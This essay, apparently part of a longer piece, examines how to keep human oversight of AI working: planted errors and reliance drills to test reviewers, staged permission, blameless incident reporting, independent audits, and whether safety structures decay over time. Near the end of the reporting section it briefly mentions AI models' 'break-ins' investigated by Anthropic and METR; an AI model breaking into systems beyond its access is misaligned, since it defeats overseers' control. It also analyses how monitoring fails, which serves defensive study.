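Airports have used planted errors for decades. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener has to spot it. The software then reveals that the threat was false and records whether the screener caught it. A screener could otherwise work for years without seeing a bomb.

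People are bad at finding things they rarely see. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Showing screeners false threats measures their attention and also makes threats common enough to expect.

Practice with X-ray images doesn't guarantee that screeners will find real threats. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators got mock weapons or explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. One investigator had a fake bomb taped to his back, and such practice doesn't help with a pat-down.

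*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar for people who take advice from AI. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly makes the AI's advice worse and checks whether the user follows it. For example, a hospital could instruct a chatbot to give medical students a convincing false diagnosis. A student who accepted it would get a warning at first, and training if it kept happening. Companies already run similar tests by sending their staff fake scam emails.

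A drill can do harm if nobody stops it in time. Hunter and colleagues suggest letting doctors suspend drills during emergencies, and they would never run one on a live nuclear command system. Drills could also make staff anxious, lead them to reject good advice or push them to use chatbots their employer doesn't monitor. These are reasonable guesses, but Hunter and colleagues only outline experiments to test them.

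Anthropic ran the largest test of this kind with AI so far. It measured how many planted commands people caught, but not whether regular drills would have helped them catch more. Nobody has yet shown that planted errors can keep an AI's reviewers alert for years.

Planted errors are also less informative once the AI knows more than the reviewer. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, human experts score about 65% and the leading model of 2026 scores about 94%, according to the World Economic Forum. A reviewer who misses a planted error on such a question may have read it carefully but not known the answer, in which case a reminder to pay attention would not help.

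It is also difficult to make the planted errors resemble the AI's own. Ghanem suggests checking this by dividing the share of the AI's own errors that a reviewer misses by the share of independently planted errors that they miss. If the ratio is 1, the planted errors are a fair guide. If a reviewer misses 10% of the planted errors but 30% of the AI's own, the ratio is 3. If 1% of the AI's outputs are wrong, an estimate based on the planted errors would be that one bad output gets through for every 1,000 outputs, when in fact three do. Calculating the ratio requires experts to check a sample of real outputs thoroughly, which is expensive.

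A company can base a bonus on planted errors, but they are useful without one because reviewers learn what they missed. The organisation's own incentives may be a bigger obstacle, since these tests might show that its human oversight hardly works, and some managers would rather not know that.

### Permission in stages

A randomised trial can show whether an AI's work still needs a human check, whereas planted errors can show only whether people are doing the checking. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, an AI scored each mammogram for risk. In the AI group, most scans then went to one radiologist instead of the usual two, while those with the highest scores still went to two. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two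 radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. According to ecancer, interim results had shown that screening with AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The trial is much stronger evidence than Utah's figures on how often physicians agree with a chatbot, because it counted cancers. A cancer that doctors diagnose between screenings may be one that both the AI and the radiologist missed. Such cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance.

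The trial supports removing one of two readers, but removing the other would need a new trial. The radiologists had also presumably learned to read mammograms without AI. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed cancer specialists for a year and found that early gains from AI hid a loss of expertise. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that there is a general danger of AI improving people's results while their own understanding gets worse. If they are right, hospitals will need to keep testing their radiologists as well as their software.

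Permission also has to be reversible. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

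California's decision was consistent with that figure, because a good average over 270 million miles is weak evidence of how the cars handle a closed freeway, which they rarely encounter. The state withdrew only the permission that the new evidence had called into question, and the cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. It also acted before anyone got hurt, which it had not done with Cruise.

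The FAA has used staged permission to decide whether to trust Boeing again. In 2019 it took over the final safety checks on each new 737 MAX. From September 2025 the FAA and Boeing did these checks in alternate weeks, and in July 2026 the FAA returned the checks to Boeing because their findings had been similar (Funk, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, 2026).

Alternating the checks between Boeing and the FAA was sensible because it allowed a direct comparison. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing results, and Boeing's inspectors may be less careful now that the comparison is over. Similar findings can also mean that Boeing and the FAA miss the same things. In January 2024 a panel flew off a nearly new 737 MAX in mid-air, although the FAA was doing the final checks at the time. These checks also cover individual planes leaving the factory, not new designs,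 where delegation went wrong before the two crashes.

Staged permission relies heavily on incentives. This mostly works well, because a company that wants the next stage has a reason to produce evidence. But the company also has a reason to make that evidence flattering, so someone else should choose the measure. The structure works poorly for very rare disasters. Sweden could run its trial because screening finds cancers every week, but a company whose AI might cause one disaster in a century can't wait for enough disasters to compare two groups.

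### Reports without blame and independent investigations

Near misses are more common than disasters, so an organisation that hears about them can learn of a danger early. People won't report them if they expect punishment. Shortly before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, its workers answered a confidential survey about safety. One was petrified of dropping anything from a height "because I'm afraid of getting fired", not because it might hurt someone. *Engineering a Safer World* reports that many workers entered false data in the rig's safety-tracking system, which gave the company a distorted picture of how safe the rig was.

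The threat of dismissal gave workers an incentive to work safely, but also to hide mistakes. Liability could have the same effect on an AI company, whose lawyers may worry that a frank report on a near miss will help someone sue after an accident. Higher stakes can therefore make a company more careful but less well informed.

American aviation deals with this by separating reports from punishment. Since 1976, pilots and controllers have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The FAA generally doesn't penalise someone for an unintentional violation that they report within ten days. SUBSAFE takes a similar approach to its audits, which aim to make submarines safer rather than to judge individuals. About 80% of a typical audit team comes from other SUBSAFE facilities, so the auditors also learn things they can use at their own facilities. A report of any significant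 problem, with a first account of its causes, must reach headquarters within 24 hours.

Reports still depend on people noticing that something is wrong, which is harder for those who trust the system. It is also difficult to tell when reporting has become less reliable, because a fall in reports might mean that there are fewer problems or that people are more afraid to report them.

Independent investigators help because organisations tend to accept the first plausible explanation of their own accidents. Three years after the Black Hawk shootdown, GAO found errors in the Air Force's account of it. Anthropic, to its credit, revised its explanation of its models' break-ins within two months, but METR's independent investigation will better test whether the new explanation is right.

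Most of this is untested for AI. New York's RAISE Act will at least penalise companies for failing to report a critical incident rather than for having one, which seems right.

### Outside audits

Illinois will be the first state to require large frontier AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much the audits help will depend on what the auditors examine. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA staff overseeing manufacturers often caught minor problems such as paperwork errors instead of faults that could endanger an aircraft, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure notes. An auditor who reads an AI company's safety policy and confirms that it employs reviewers will learn little about whether those reviewers catch errors,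 and would learn far more by planting errors in the work they review.

It also matters who pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

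This is some of the best evidence that incentives matter, because the inspections stayed the same and only the auditors' incentives changed. It also suggests that having the state choose the auditor would be a cheap way to improve laws like Illinois's. But pollution is easy to measure, and even an honest auditor of an AI company might not know what to look for.

Even a well-paid, independent auditor may miss the same faults as the developer if both rely on the same AI model. Ghanem describes an experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. AI models trained on similar data might share even more failures, and one study that Ghanem cites found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. Nobody has measured how often AI systems that build, defend and test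 the same software fail together. Auditors can reduce the risk with tools that work differently, such as mathematical proof, though these cover only some kinds of fault.

Outside reviewers found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own agents, and the company then extended its monitoring. But reviewers need access, and those who examined DeepMind's safety case had too little contact with the company to learn whether it had used the document in its decisions. The draft SAFE AI Act would solve the access problem by putting government evaluators inside AI companies, though evaluators who work alongside a company's staff every day may come to adopt its views, as some FAA managers apparently did with Boeing.

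### Can any structure last?

People have long argued about whether organisations can keep dangerous technology safe for decades. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. He thought that accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. In such systems, parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see, and trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Extra safety devices can increase the danger by adding complexity. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as a safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

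High reliability theorists are more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents. They think these organisations succeed because leaders value safety as much as performance, staff share a culture that lets them act on their own judgement, everyone learns from mistakes, and important people and equipment have backups.

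The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many close calls, even though no weapon had ever exploded by accident, a record that seemed to support high reliability theory. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it, and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin the wrong alarm rang, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

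Backups caused some of the danger. In 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. The Air Force kept a bomber over the early-warning radar there so that its crew could check for a Soviet attack if the radar went silent. Had the bomber hit the radar station, the crash could have looked like a Soviet attack. Sagan also found that the organisations often played down or hid their close calls instead of learning from them.

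These cases are a good reason to doubt that any structure lasts, but they are not conclusive, because something still prevented a disaster in each one. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) credits conservative engineering, including a refusal to use software for critical functions. Sagan would probably give luck a larger share, and we can't tell from the absence of accidental explosions how close the worst cases came.

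*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that both normal accident theory and high reliability theory are flawed. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart, so it isn't tightly coupled. The aircraft carriers that researchers studied were operating in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. These successes are therefore weak evidence about complex systems under pressure. But the paper also finds Perrow too pessimistic, because the only remedy he considered was adding backups. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design, install an interlock, or add protection that works whatever the cause of an accident, as lifeboats do when a ship sinks.

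Loosening tight coupling seems the most practical approach for AI. An agent that can change thousands of machines within seconds is tightly coupled, but its owner can send each change to a few machines first and keep a way to undo it. The faulty CrowdStrike update would have done far less damage if it had gone to 8,500 computers before the other 8.5 million. These measures also don't depend on anyone staying suspicious of the AI.

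When oversight depends on people staying suspicious, it matters how quickly their vigilance fades. The Navy's SUBSAFE program went about two decades without losing a certified submarine before reviewers found that it had grown complacent, and the Navy then repaired the program. Anthropic's testers became much less watchful within a single session. An audit every two years can catch a slow decline like SUBSAFE's, but it is far too infrequent to catch one as fast as the testers'.
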